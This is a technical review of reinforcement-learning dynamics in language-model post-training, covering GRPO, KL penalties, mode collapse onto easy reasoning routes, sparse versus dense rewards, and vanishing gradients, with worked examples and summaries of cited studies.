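Sinha and colleagues argue for a much faster change, in which the log-odds grow linearly, so the odds grow exponentially and collapse is unavoidable. But linear growth needs a constant advantage, and here the advantage drops from 0.798 to about 0.005 by t = 100. Lochab and colleagues obtain the same drift for GRPO, proportional to the advantage times p_1 − p_2. Their claim that the drift accelerates as the gap widens also fails to account for the shrinking advantage.

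The square root applies when there is one way to fail. With N equally common ways to fail, the same argument gives growth as t^(N/(N+1)), which is nearly proportional to time when N is large. GRPO also slows the decline of the advantage by dividing by the standard deviation. A success then has an advantage of √(failure rate / success rate), which is 0.10 at 99% accuracy. The division makes less difference with small groups, because by then every answer in most groups gets the same reward.

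So collapse is certain only in the limit, and a finite run may stop well short of it. Suppose two equally rewarded routes start at 11% and 10%, so the odds of the first over the second are 1.1. By the time 99% of outputs are correct, exact updates have raised those odds to only about 1.9 if there is one kind of failure, or to about 70 if the failures are spread over very many outputs. In the worked example, where the odds start at 100, they reach about 2,000 in the first case and 39,000 in the second at the same accuracy. The mechanism reliably enlarges a big initial gap, but its effect on a small one depends on details that the softmax model leaves out.

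Sampling noise can also decide between routes that start out nearly equal. Lochab and colleagues trained a small softmax policy with three correct outputs. GRPO concentrated on one output if it was more common at the start. When all outputs started out equally likely, GRPO still ended on a single correct one, but chance determined which. Collapse onto one route is therefore evidence that the route was easy only if repeated runs with different random seeds end on the same route. The exclusive-choice runs all ended on the same format, which is unlikely to happen by chance alone.

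There is some evidence of narrow output from a language model too. Sinha and colleagues trained Gemma-3 4B on puzzles with several valid answers, any of which earned a reward of 1. After GRPO, repeated sampling recovered 16% of the valid answers to puzzles about cause and effect, 32% for block structures and 9.5% for logical expressions. Dividing each reward by how often its outcome appeared in the group raised these figures to 44%, 90% and 61%. This supports the idea that weighting by frequency narrows the output. But they report no figures for the model before GRPO, so it is unclear how much of the narrowness GRPO added.

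### When the hard route earns more

If the rewards differ, the objective is highest when the model always takes the route with the larger reward, and exact gradients eventually lead there. In the worked example with a reward of 4 for the hard route, the easy route still takes over first, passing 99% while the hard route falls to about 0.05%. The hard route then begins to gain, because its advantage is still close to 3 while the easy route's is almost zero. It overtakes only at around t = 700, although the easy route had reached 90% by about t = 10. If the run were stopped at t = 100, the model would appear firmly settled on the easy route, which earns a quarter as much reward.

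Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that this recovery always happens with exact gradients and a single choice. After t updates, the shortfall from the best possible reward shrinks at least as fast as 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability that the best action has at any point in training. The same form of bound applies to a route that starts at 0.05% and one that starts at 5%, but the constant can be 10,000 times larger for the rarer route.

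In one example, a policy chose among three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, it had nearly converged on the best action after 100 iterations. Swapping the first two probabilities changed each by only four percentage points, but it made the second-best action more common than the best. The policy then moved towards the second-best action first and needed more than 7,000 iterations to leave it.

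The delay can be far longer when there are many choices in a row. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) constructed a chain of states on which the exact softmax gradient takes at least exponentially many iterations to come near the best policy, even though all actions start out equally likely and no state offers more than three. The policy improves in each main state only after it has improved in earlier ones, and the delays compound. Writing a long answer also involves a series of choices, but this chain was designed as a worst case. The result shows that eventual convergence can be useless in practice, but it does not provide an estimate of the delay for a language model.

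### Sampled updates and committal rates

These results assume exact gradients, averaged over everything the policy might produce. Training with samples can go wrong permanently. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) introduced the committal rate to measure that risk. If the policy happens to sample the same route at every step, and q_t is the total probability of all the other routes after t such steps, the committal rate is the highest power α for which q_t shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^α (strictly, the upper limit of such powers). An algorithm with a high rate quickly makes the other routes unlikely, using rewards from only one route.

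The critical committal rate is 1, because above it an unbroken run of one route can last forever. If q_t is 1/(t + 1), the chance of T steps without an interruption is 1/(T + 1), which goes to zero, so the policy is certain to try something else eventually. If q_t starts at 1/2 and halves at each step, the chance of never trying anything else is about 29%. Mei and colleagues proved that an algorithm can be certain of reaching the best route only if its committal rate on every worse route is at most 1. Meeting this condition is not sufficient, since an algorithm that never updates also meets it.

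The ordinary softmax gradient has a committal rate of 1, and its sampled version converges in probability to the best route. The natural policy gradient, which rescales each update to allow for the shape of the softmax function, converges much faster when gradients are exact. When gradients are estimated from samples, its committal rate is infinite, and it has some chance of settling permanently on any route, including the worst. Mei and colleagues describe PPO as based on the natural gradient, and give this risk as a reason why practical results vary so much between random seeds.

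It is less clear what follows for GRPO. Mei and colleagues' analysis uses positive rewards and, in the cases that lock in, no baseline, so every sample of a route strengthens it. In GRPO, a group whose samples all earn the same reward produces no update, so once every sample succeeds by the easy route, the hard route cannot be pushed any lower. The hard route loses probability earlier, while groups still contain failures and the easy route's successes score above the group average. It may then be so rare that an ordinary training run ends before it appears often enough to recover, which in practice is as bad as lock-in. Mei and colleagues also show that even the natural gradient reaches the best route with certainty when the baseline is set between the best and second-best rewards.

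Turner and Einhorn had earlier suggested, in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* (2023), that the baseline may also contribute to mode collapse. They considered a model that earns more for writing "wedding" than "party". Each time it writes "party", its baseline, an estimate of the average reward, falls. The next "wedding" then earns more than the estimate, so its score rises again, without limit. Commenters blamed poor exploration rather than the fluctuating estimate. The softmax equation mostly supports them, because the score for "wedding" would grow forever even with an exact baseline, since no finite score gives a probability of 1.

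### What a KL penalty changes

A KL penalty changes the destination as well as the path. For a choice among routes, with starting policy π₀, the penalised objective is

Σ_i p_i r_i − β Σ_i p_i log(p_i / π₀,i)

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one route to another must bring no gain, so r_i − β log(p_i / π₀,i) has the same value for every route. Solving for p_i gives

p_i ∝ π₀,i · exp(r_i / β)

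*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a short proof that this is the only maximum. At this maximum, every route that the starting policy can produce keeps some probability. The odds of route i over route j are their starting odds times exp((r_i − r_j)/β).

If the rewards are equal, that factor is 1, and the optimum keeps the starting odds between the two routes for any positive β. In the worked example with β = 0.04, failures almost disappear, the easy route ends at 99%, and the hard route ends at 1%, five times its initial rate. Without the penalty, the hard route would fall to zero. The model rarely takes the hard route in either case, so a run that ends at 99% easy answers may have reached its optimum exactly.

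*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that the optimum itself tends to put most of its probability on a few outputs when β is low and the verifiable rewards are equal. With the usual form of the penalty, this happens because equally rewarded outputs keep the relative probabilities they had in the starting model, and a small β turns even slight differences in reward into large changes in the odds.

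The second effect can make a hard route more common than an easy one at the optimum. If the hard route earns 4 and the easy route earns 1, this happens whenever 3/β exceeds log 100, which means β must be below about 0.65. At β = 0.04, the easy route would have almost no probability left. A model that still prefers the easy route under these rewards has not reached the optimum, and the explanation must be the path that training took.

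The same conclusion does not follow when the difference in reward is small. Suppose that the hard route is only a little more accurate and earns 0.05 more on average. At β = 0.04, the coefficient in *DeepSeekMath*, the optimum still favours the easy route by about 29 to 1. At 0.001, the value for R1-Zero, the hard route wins overwhelmingly. (Each replacement of R1-Zero's reference model also made any imbalance that had built up by then part of the new starting odds.)

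This test applies to the free-choice experiment of Sanyal and colleagues, where dropping the think tags seemed to reduce the reward by about 0.55 per answer. At β = 0.1, the smaller of the two values they compared, a difference of 0.55 multiplies the odds of thinking first by about 245. The optimum would therefore favour thinking first unless the starting model used answer tags alone more than 245 times as often. Without the initial rates, we cannot tell whether those runs reached their optimum.

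### A theorem about chains of reasoning

*Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis from a single choice among routes to branching chains of reasoning steps within an answer, and describes the result as a simplicity bias. In the paper's model, a chain passes through L layers of states, each standing for an assertion such as an equation. Some next steps are likely, with a probability of the order of 1/M, where M is the largest number of likely steps from any state. Others are much rarer. A chain is easy if all its steps are likely and hard if at least one is rare, so "easy" again refers to the starting model's probabilities.

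A chain is valid for a task if it solves at least some of the task's questions. For each question, only some valid chains lead to the correct answer. Bu and colleagues make the crucial assumption that a valid chain's chance of being correct is proportional to its probability among the valid chains. They base this on the common practice of measuring a problem's difficulty by how rarely a model solves it.

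From these assumptions they derive an advantage gap. Where an easy chain and a hard chain part ways, the next step on the easy chain has the larger advantage. In REINFORCE, the difference between the two score updates, hard minus easy, is

(A_hard − A_easy) + V (p_hard − p_easy)

where A is the advantage of the next step, p its probability and V the expected reward from the state at which the chains divide. Neither term favours the hard chain, and the first is strictly negative, so its odds fall with every update. The theorem states that REINFORCE, PPO, GRPO and a method that fine-tunes the model on its own successful answers can all push the probability of every valid hard chain below any chosen level, given enough steps and no KL penalty. The model then almost always fails on questions that only a hard chain can solve.

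The first of the two terms makes this case different from one where two routes earn equal rewards. In the theorem, easy chains are correct more often, so they earn more on average. The policy also chooses its steps from the type of question and its current state, without seeing the particular question. Under that restriction, always using the most reliable chain maximises expected reward. The optimal policy therefore leaves out hard chains, so their loss results from the objective as well as from the path training takes.

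A language model receives the question as input. In Bu and colleagues' example of comparing decimals, reading from left to right is enough for "3.9 > 3.11?", but "0.8 + 3.1 > 2.11 + 1.0?" requires arithmetic first. A model could learn to tell these apart by the plus signs and use the hard chain only where it is needed. The theorem does not cover a policy that can do this.

In their simulation, which had four layers of two states each, the easy chain for the target task was correct on 73% of questions and the best hard chain on 13%. REINFORCE raised the share of valid easy chains from 22% to 94% of outputs and cut valid hard ones from 8% to 3%. With a KL penalty, GRPO produced 46% easy and 16% hard, close to the starting ratio, and rejecting overly easy samples had a similar effect. Losing hard chains did little harm on the target task, where the chance of success within 30 attempts stayed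 near the 71% measured before training. On a second task that used some of the same states, that chance fell from 95% to between 35% and 48% under the unpenalised methods.

Bu and colleagues warn against applying their theorem directly to large models. It assumes a linear softmax model instead of a transformer, a fixed number of steps, and next steps that depend only on the current state. It also leaves out the erratic updates that they say can occur when a model hardly ever succeeds at a task. Their proof uses exact expected gradients and keeps every rare step above a fixed minimum probability, so each hard chain contributes to every update. But in real training with eight rollouts per prompt, a route that starts at a rate of 0.2% is missing from 98% of groups.

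## Sparse reward and exploration: routes that are never sampled

The simplest reason a model may not learn a hard route to reward is that it never samples that route. Policy optimisation learns from the policy's own rollouts, so if none of them takes the hard route, training cannot reinforce it, however large the reward would have been. In this section, a route is "easy" if the starting model samples it often enough for some successes to occur during training.

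Two separate problems can prevent a policy from learning a route to reward. The policy may almost never produce the required behaviour (poor exploration), or it may receive no reward for coming close (sparse reward). These problems usually occur together, but researchers have changed one without changing the other.

### How often a group contains a success

The chance that a group of G rollouts contains at least one success is the same as pass@G. At a success rate of p, it is

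1 − (1 − p)^G

When p is much smaller than 1/G, this is roughly Gp.

| Success rate p | At least one success in 8 | At least one success in 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 3.5% | 25% | 90% |
| 0.5% | 3.9% | 27% |
| 0.05% | 0.4% | 3.2% |

With groups of eight attempts, a model that succeeds 3.5% of the time gets at least one success in about one group out of four, and a model that succeeds 0.5% of the time does so in about one group out of 25.

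When the rollouts in a group are all wrong or all right, each has an advantage of zero, so the policy learns nothing from their reward. A KL penalty still acts on such a group, but it only pulls the policy back towards its starting point. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026) gives the probability of such a group as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the chance that a rollout is right and G is the number of rollouts in the group. This probability is high for both very hard and very easy prompts. Before training, the small open model Qwen3-1.7B got either none or all of eight attempts right on 51.4% of 37,970 mathematics problems.

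*What Broke & Why* describes a run on a task the model could not do at all. The reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps.

One success can end a stall like this. In a group of eight rollouts with a single success, GRPO gives the success an advantage of +2.65 and each failure −0.38. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a model on one hard problem and found that the reward often stayed at zero until a rollout succeeded, after which the model learned quickly. But groups with a success are rare, so the average signal is weak. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that GRPO's expected signal for correctness shrinks in proportion to the success probability p as p approaches zero.

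### Raising and lowering the initial rate

Clay and colleagues tested how much the initial rate matters by changing it before reinforcement learning began. The target behaviour was to produce one exact film quotation, the line comparing life to a box of chocolates. They fine-tuned two copies of each of four open models. They raised the rate in one copy by training it to produce the quotation 20% of the time and other film quotations the rest of the time. They lowered the rate in the other until it almost never produced the line.

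They then trained every version with a sparse reward. An output containing the exact quotation earned 1, minus a deduction of at most 0.5 for extra text. Any other output earned 0. They repeated the runs with a dense reward, which gives partial credit. The table shows how often each model produced the quotation, measured on 10,000 outputs.

| Model | Raised copy, before | Raised copy, after sparse reward | Unmodified, before | Unmodified, after sparse reward | Unmodified, after dense reward |
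|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.75% | 99.6% | 3.52% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.04% | 98.7% | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.96% | 92.5% | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |

With sparse reward, all the raised copies learned the quotation, and all the suppressed copies started at 0% and stayed there. The unmodified models fell in between. Qwen2-7B started at about 3.5%, made no visible progress for roughly 40 steps, and then learned the line almost perfectly. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5%, and Clay and colleagues write that it failed entirely because it was so unlikely to produce the exact sequence by chance.

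Their own figures suggest that Qwen3-1.7B may only have needed more training. It ended at 10.0%, about twenty times its initial rate, so it must have sampled the quotation and earned reward for it. As the previous section showed, a rare route's score rises at a rate proportional to its probability, and a given rise in score adds more probability to a route that already has more. The probability therefore grows at a rate roughly proportional to its square, and the wait before it takes off is inversely proportional to its initial value. By this rule, a model starting at 0.48% needs about seven times as long as one starting at 3.52%, or nearly 300 steps instead of 40. A model that has climbed from 0.48% to 10% has already completed about 95% of the wait.

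The other small model fits this reading. Under the same rule, the amount of training completed is proportional to 1/(initial rate) − 1/(final rate). This value is 198 for Qwen3-1.7B and 182 for Qwen2-1.5B, and the two should be about equal if the runs had the same length and settings. Two models are very little evidence, and Clay and colleagues do not give the group size for these runs, but the results look more like a long delay than a fixed threshold between 0.5% and 3.5%.

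The comparison between 3.5% and 0.5% also involves two different models, one about four times the size of the other. Comparing copies of the same model avoids this problem. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 14% to 98.7%, but only from 0.48% to 10%. Fine-tuning probably changed more than the starting rate, though. A model fine-tuned on a quotation may also represent it better internally, so each rewarded sample has a larger effect.

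### The coverage principle

Clay and colleagues present these results as support for the coverage principle, a term from Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*. In the original paper, it is a claim about pretraining: learning to predict the next token tends to produce a model that gives good responses at least some probability. Chen and colleagues measure this with the coverage profile,

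Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = P[ π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N ]

Here π̂ is the model, π is a distribution of good responses, and y is a response drawn from π. The profile is the share of good responses that are at least N times less likely under the model than under π, so a low value means good coverage. Suppose a prompt has one good answer, and the model gives it 0.5% of the time. That answer is 200 times less likely under the model than under π, so the model fails to cover it at N = 8 but covers it at N = 256.

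Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N, a method that samples N responses and keeps the best one. For methods like GRPO, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary. Best-of-N leaves the model unchanged, whereas in reinforcement learning, training on the first success is likely to make the second come sooner. A proof about a fixed number of samples therefore doesn't directly give a minimum initial success rate for reinforcement learning.

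A model's average prediction error is also a poor guide to its coverage. On a graph task, Chen and colleagues found that coverage could get worse during training while the average divergence from the data kept falling. Finding out how often a model initially takes a rare route requires sampling from the model and counting how often the route appears.

### Dense reward from the same starting model

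In the quotation task, the dense reward was 1 − D/n, where D is the number of single-character edits needed to turn the output into the target and n is the length of the longer of the two, so a half-correct line earned more than an unrelated one. Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.8% with this reward and 10.0% with the sparse one. Both runs started from the same model with the same initial rate, so the difference comes from the reward, apart from any variation between runs.

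Clay and colleagues found a larger effect on a problem from the 2025 AIME, which asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51, and both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is 117. For the dense reward, another language model checked each solution for five steps, worth between 0.05 and 0.25 each, and a correct final answer earned 1. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the problem in 3.9% of 128 attempts before training, 10.2% after training with sparse reward and 92.2% after training with dense reward.

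So dense reward can teach a behaviour that sparse reward did not teach the same model in the same experiment. Clay and colleagues conclude that the limits often attributed to reinforcement learning come from sparse reward, and that a dense enough reward can teach behaviours that the starting model has almost no chance of producing. Their evidence supports this for initial rates of 0.5% and 3.9%. At zero it points the other way. Dense reward did not help the unmodified Qwen3-8B or the suppressed copies to produce the quotation, although edit distance gives different scores to different wrong outputs and so provides a signal without any exact success. (A count of zero in 10,000 samples still allows a true rate of up to about 0.03%.)

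The five steps also helped the AIME model a good deal. Clay and colleagues wrote them from a known solution to a single problem and describe the set-up as idealised. Few designers can provide such a detailed reward for every problem in a training set.

A reward for partial success can also create new routes to reward. On the AIME problem, the suppressed copy's average dense reward climbed to about 0.6, but it never gave the correct answer. Clay and colleagues interpret this as the model relearning the intermediate steps. But their reward function gave exactly 0.6 for the wrong answer 118, which results from counting (0, 0) twice, so the copy may have learned to give that answer every time. It would also have earned 0.6 by completing all five steps and then writing some other wrong number.

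The sparse AIME run doesn't fit the exploration account very well. Clay and colleagues say that the model stalled because it rarely sampled the complete chain of reasoning, but it started at 3.9% accuracy, slightly above the rate at which Qwen2-7B sampled its quotation before learning it. With groups of eight, about 27% of groups would have contained a correct answer. One possible reason for the different outcomes is that the quotation is a single string, so every success reinforces the same tokens, while correct solutions to a mathematics problem can differ a great deal.

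### Changing the reward or changing the samples

A two-stage experiment shows more clearly how dense reward helps. Sun, Cao and colleagues (*RL Grokking Recipe*, 2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs in an invented language based on a puzzle game. The model solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts at each. It learned nothing when rewarded only for programs that passed every test. When rewarded for the fraction of tests passed, it improved for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than 0.01% of its programs passing every test.

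Sun and colleagues then used the partial reward only as a warm-up and switched to the all-or-nothing reward. The share of fully correct programs stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%. Each step used 768 rollouts, so even a success rate of one in 10,000 would have produced about 35 successes over those steps. The warm-up had apparently made full solutions common enough for the all-or-nothing reward to work, though it had not taught the model to solve the task. On a harder family of puzzles, the same warm-up never produced a full solution.

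Dense rewards may not help a model learn a task it cannot initially solve. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on such a task, finding paths through a graph. One of the methods they tried, VinePPO, scores a step by sampling continuations from before and after it and comparing how often they succeed. No continuation succeeded, so every step scored zero. Another method used a stronger model to judge the steps, and about half of them received a nonzero score. The model being trained still failed, and often filled its answers with repeated characters. Adding easier graphs of a suitable kind to the training data enabled the model to learn the task, with no change to the algorithm.

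Qu and colleagues instead changed what the model sampled and kept the reward sparse. In half the training prompts, they gave it the first part of a human-written solution to a hard problem and asked it to continue from there. Only a correct final answer earned reward, and the model never trained on the human text. Once the model could reach correct answers, the sparse reward was enough for it to learn to solve some of the problems unaided too. With 16 attempts per problem, it solved 10% more of a hard training set.

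Qu and colleagues also tried a bonus for less predictable tokens, looser clipping, and an objective that rewards at least one success among several attempts. None of these made more of the hard problems solvable than ordinary training did. The bonus made the model's outputs increasingly random without leading it to correct solutions.

Theoretical results support the same two remedies. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps with two options at each, and only one path is correct. A policy that chooses at random finds it about once in a million attempts. If every correct step earns a reward, the policy can learn the choices one at a time. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) proves that rewarding intermediate steps gives an exponential saving of this kind in a simple tree of reasoning paths. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) proves a similar gap in the worst case for a method that keeps the final reward but starts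 the policy partway along a solution, so that it learns the last steps first and then works backwards.

A larger group is a cruder way to find rare successes. In *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR*, Yu, Jang and Yu (2026) trained models with GRPO on easy, medium or hard problems, using group sizes of 4, 8 or 16. Larger groups consistently raised pass@256 on the hard set, as the exploration account predicts, but they lowered it on the easy set. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to the model over-learning a few familiar templates.

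The case for dense reward is much weaker where the model already succeeds fairly often. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a reward that, like VinePPO's, scores parts of a solution by sampling continuations from them (*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*). After the same number of updates, the model trained with this reward scored 1.5 percentage points higher on mathematics problems than one trained with ordinary GRPO. But the continuations used 91% of all generated tokens, and with equal token budgets it scored 14.3 points lower.

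### When the hard route is sampled and still loses

Poor exploration cannot explain why a hard route disappears if the policy samples it regularly. A route that the policy initially takes in 10% of samples appears at least once in 57% of groups of eight. If that route earns full reward and still disappears, the cause must be how training weights the successful samples. In the *Thinkless* experiment, for example, plain GRPO collapsed to one mode from a balanced start.

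Clay and colleagues trained each model towards one target at a time, and in the sparse runs only the quotation earned reward. Their results show how a behaviour's initial rate affects whether and how fast a model learns it, but not which of two rewarded behaviours a model would come to produce more often.

A second rewarded route would also make the exploration problem worse. A rare behaviour keeps most of its probability until its first success if nothing else is rewarded, but loses probability if the model is learning an easier route in the meantime. In the previous section's worked example, the hard route fell from 0.2% to 0.04% as the easy one took over, which would reduce the share of groups of eight containing it from 1.6% to 0.3%. A route can therefore disappear from the rollouts because an easier one has displaced it, so its absence late in training does not show that poor exploration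 was the cause. Counts of the route in the first few steps are much better evidence.

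## Gradient strength and what the model already represents

A model can sample a rewarded behaviour regularly and still learn it slowly. The rewards for a prompt may hardly vary, which makes the average update for that prompt small. The behaviour may also depend on something the model represents poorly, so that each rewarded sample changes the model very little. In this section, an "easy" prompt is one that the model often answers correctly, and an "easy" feature is one that the model already represents clearly.

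These two reasons match the two factors in Bay and Yearick's formula for the GRPO update. One factor is the standard deviation σ of the group's rewards, which depends only on how many rollouts succeed. The other is the difference in average gradient between correct and wrong rollouts, which depends on how the model's parameters produce the two kinds of answer.

### Prompts on which every output earns about the same

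Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the expected gradient for a prompt is close to zero whenever the reward's standard deviation under the model is small. If almost every output earns about the expected reward V, almost every advantage is near zero. It makes no difference whether V is high or low, so a model that reliably earns a mediocre reward gets hardly any signal to do better. The theorem puts a ceiling on the gradient:

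‖∇V‖ ≤ 6 L γ · SD^(2/3)

Here L is the output length in tokens, and γ measures how sensitive the model's token scores are to its parameters. The ceiling is only about three times lower for a prompt the model solves 1% of the time than for one it solves half the time, but the actual gradient can fall much faster. For a single softmax choice with one correct answer of probability p, the gradient on that answer's score is p(1 − p), the square of the reward's standard deviation.

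Supervised training on the correct answer has a gradient of 1 − p on the same score. At p = 1%, this gradient is 0.99, compared with 0.0099 for reinforcement learning. Razin and colleagues proved for a simple linear model that the time reinforcement learning needs to make the correct answer the most probable one grows at least as fast as 1/SD², while the time supervised training needs grows only about as fast as log(1/SD). Lowering p from 1% to 0.01% multiplies 1/SD² by about 100 and log(1/SD) by about two.

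They also tested whether the small gradient itself caused the trouble, or just the difficulty of estimating it from samples. They trained small networks on tasks with so few possible answers that they could calculate the expected gradient exactly. One task was MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. In pretraining, each image had several labels, some of them random, and the network learned to spread its probability over them. Reinforcement learning then gave +1 for one label and −1 for all others. When the rewarded label was among an image's pretraining labels, the network learned it easily. When it was not, nearly every guess earned −1, and the network could not reach a high reward in a reasonable time even with exact gradients. With supervised training, the network quickly learned the correct labels for both groups of images.

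This rules out unlucky sampling as the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule out a low initial rate, because an exact gradient still weights each label by its probability, and the labels the network failed to learn had very low probabilities. So for a prompt with one correct answer, the vanishing gradient is the same effect as the factor p_i in the softmax update rule.

Language models showed a similar pattern. Razin and colleagues tested GPT-2 and T5-base, both very small by current standards, on seven text-generation tasks. In three of the tasks, many prompts had low rewards that hardly varied, and the model often continued the input text instead of answering a question about a story or describing a table. On two of these three tasks, the correlations between the initial standard deviation of a prompt's reward and the change in that reward were 0.48 and 0.46 under reinforcement learning,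 but 0.05 and 0.16 under supervised training.

Raising the learning rate, raising the sampling temperature and adding a bonus for randomness did not help. A higher learning rate enlarges the whole batch's update but leaves each prompt's share of it unchanged, and the same is true of Adam, the optimiser used in the experiments. A short phase of supervised training helped. On the story questions, supervised training with 1% of the labelled examples and 40% of the usual steps was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it reached after the full supervised phase.

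### A prompt solved half the time against one solved 1% of the time

GRPO divides by the standard deviation separately for each prompt, so it does change how much each prompt contributes. With very large groups and a reward of 0 or 1, the average update is proportional to p(1 − p) without the division and to its square root with it. For a prompt solved 50% of the time and one solved 1% of the time, these values are:

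| | Solved 50% | Solved 1% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the division (Dr. GRPO) | 0.25 | 0.0099 | 25 |
| With the division (GRPO) | 0.5 | 0.0995 | 5 |

This assumes that the difference in gradients between correct and wrong answers is equally large for both prompts. The fivefold figure also holds only for groups much larger than most training runs use. Bay and Yearick's exact formula gives a ratio of about 18 for groups of eight, 13 for groups of 16 and 7 for groups of 64. The division helps less in small groups because, at a solve rate of 1%, 92% of groups of eight contain no correct answer and so produce an update of zero, which rescaling can't change. Without the division, the ratio is 25 at every group size.

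Bay and Yearick simulated the consequences with 6,000 artificial prompts, each represented by a single adjustable success probability. They took the starting probabilities from the measured solve rates of real mathematics problems. With groups of eight, prompts with a solve rate below 10% or above 90% received 17.0% of the total gradient under GRPO and 14.3% under Dr. GRPO. After 150 steps, the quarter of prompts that started out hardest had an average solve rate of 99% under GRPO and 88% under Dr. GRPO. Some of that gap may come from step size, since GRPO divides by σ, which is never above 0.5, and this at least doubles every update at a given learning rate.

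*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) points to another distortion, which the division doesn't remove. Estimating the baseline from the group makes the advantage of a correct answer to a hard prompt too small on average. But in a group of eight, the shortfall before the division is about 12% at solve rates of both 1% and 50%, so it barely affects the comparison between the two prompts.

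None of this changes the relative size of the update signals for two ways of reaching the correct answer on the same prompt. If 0.9% of the model's outputs give the correct answer as a bare number and 0.1% give it with working, the bare number's update signal is nine times as large with or without the division.

The division could still indirectly affect which route the model learns, through other prompts. For example, the model might get two-digit products right by giving only the number, but need written working for five-digit products. GRPO gives the five-digit prompts relatively more weight than Dr. GRPO does. If learning to show working on those prompts carries over to others, the model becomes more likely to show working on every prompt.

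### Staying close to the starting model

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*. They propose that primacy bias, a model's excessive reliance on what it learned first, comes from the model's representations. In their account, reinforcement learning mostly reuses features from pretraining, which is enough for problems the model already handles well but not for harder ones.

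They describe this as the lazy regime. A network is in the lazy regime if training moves its parameters θ so little that a straight-line approximation around the starting point θ₀ predicts its outputs:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

In this regime, the effect of each parameter on the output stays what it was at the start. Training can turn existing features up or down, but it can't build new ones. What the network learns from one example about another then depends on a fixed quantity, the neural tangent kernel:

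K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

If K is large for two images, a step that raises the network's score on one also raises it on the other. If K is near zero, learning one does nothing for the other. Kernel alignment measures whether these links suit the task. With y as the list of correct labels, it is

yᵀKy / (‖K‖ ‖y‖²)

Alignment is high when examples with the same label have similar gradients, so each training step helps many of them at once. A lazy network needs far more data or training steps when alignment is low.

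Nguyen and colleagues first tested this on MNIST, where they could control pretraining. They varied how often each digit appeared in the pretraining data, and the rare digits are the "hard" ones. The i-th most common digit appeared in proportion to 1/i^β. At β = 1.2, the value in their main comparison, the most common digit made up about 41% of the data and the rarest about 2.6%. They then trained the network with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for the right digit.

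Training on the common digits or on all digits equally reduced pass@k. Training on the rare digits raised pass@k at first, but it later fell as the network forgot the common ones. A network that started from random parameters showed no such decline. More uneven pretraining delayed learning of the rare digits, lowered kernel alignment on them, and left more parameters unchanged.

The experiment doesn't show that poor representation caused the delay. A network that has rarely seen a digit represents it less well, but it also guesses it less often, which would slow reinforcement learning even with excellent features. The randomly initialised network differs in the same two ways, because it has no pretrained features and starts out guessing all ten digits at more similar rates. To separate the two possible causes, the experiment would need a network that had seen few examples of a digit but still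 guessed it as often as the other digits.

### Is reinforcement learning of language models lazy?

Nguyen and colleagues tested how well the straight-line approximation reproduces trained language models. They used publicly released models, including DeepScaleR and DeepCoder, and measured the KL divergence between each model and its approximation. The divergence was between 0.04 and 0.125 for four models trained with reinforcement learning, compared with 12.7 and 17.9 for two trained with supervised fine-tuning. Internal activity also shifted less under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning.

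The contrast is very large, but the two kinds of training did different things. The supervised run, with a divergence of 12.7, turned an ordinary mathematics model into one that reasons at length. DeepScaleR and DeepCoder both started from the resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model and refined it with reinforcement learning. A straight line approximates any sufficiently small change well, so the figures may mostly reflect how much each stage changed the model. Measuring how far each trained model was from its starting model would help show whether this is the case. A divergence of 0.06 from the approximation is a close fit if training moved the model by 2, but much less so if training moved it by 0.1.

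In a related result, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* that most parameters changed at a nearly constant rate throughout reinforcement learning. They tested 13 settings, with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. A straight line over time typically explained more than 70% of the variation in a parameter's value, compared with about 40% in supervised fine-tuning. The pattern held when the learning rate was increased tenfold, which suggests that small updates don't fully explain it. A model could still leave the lazy regime by moving far enough along a straight path.

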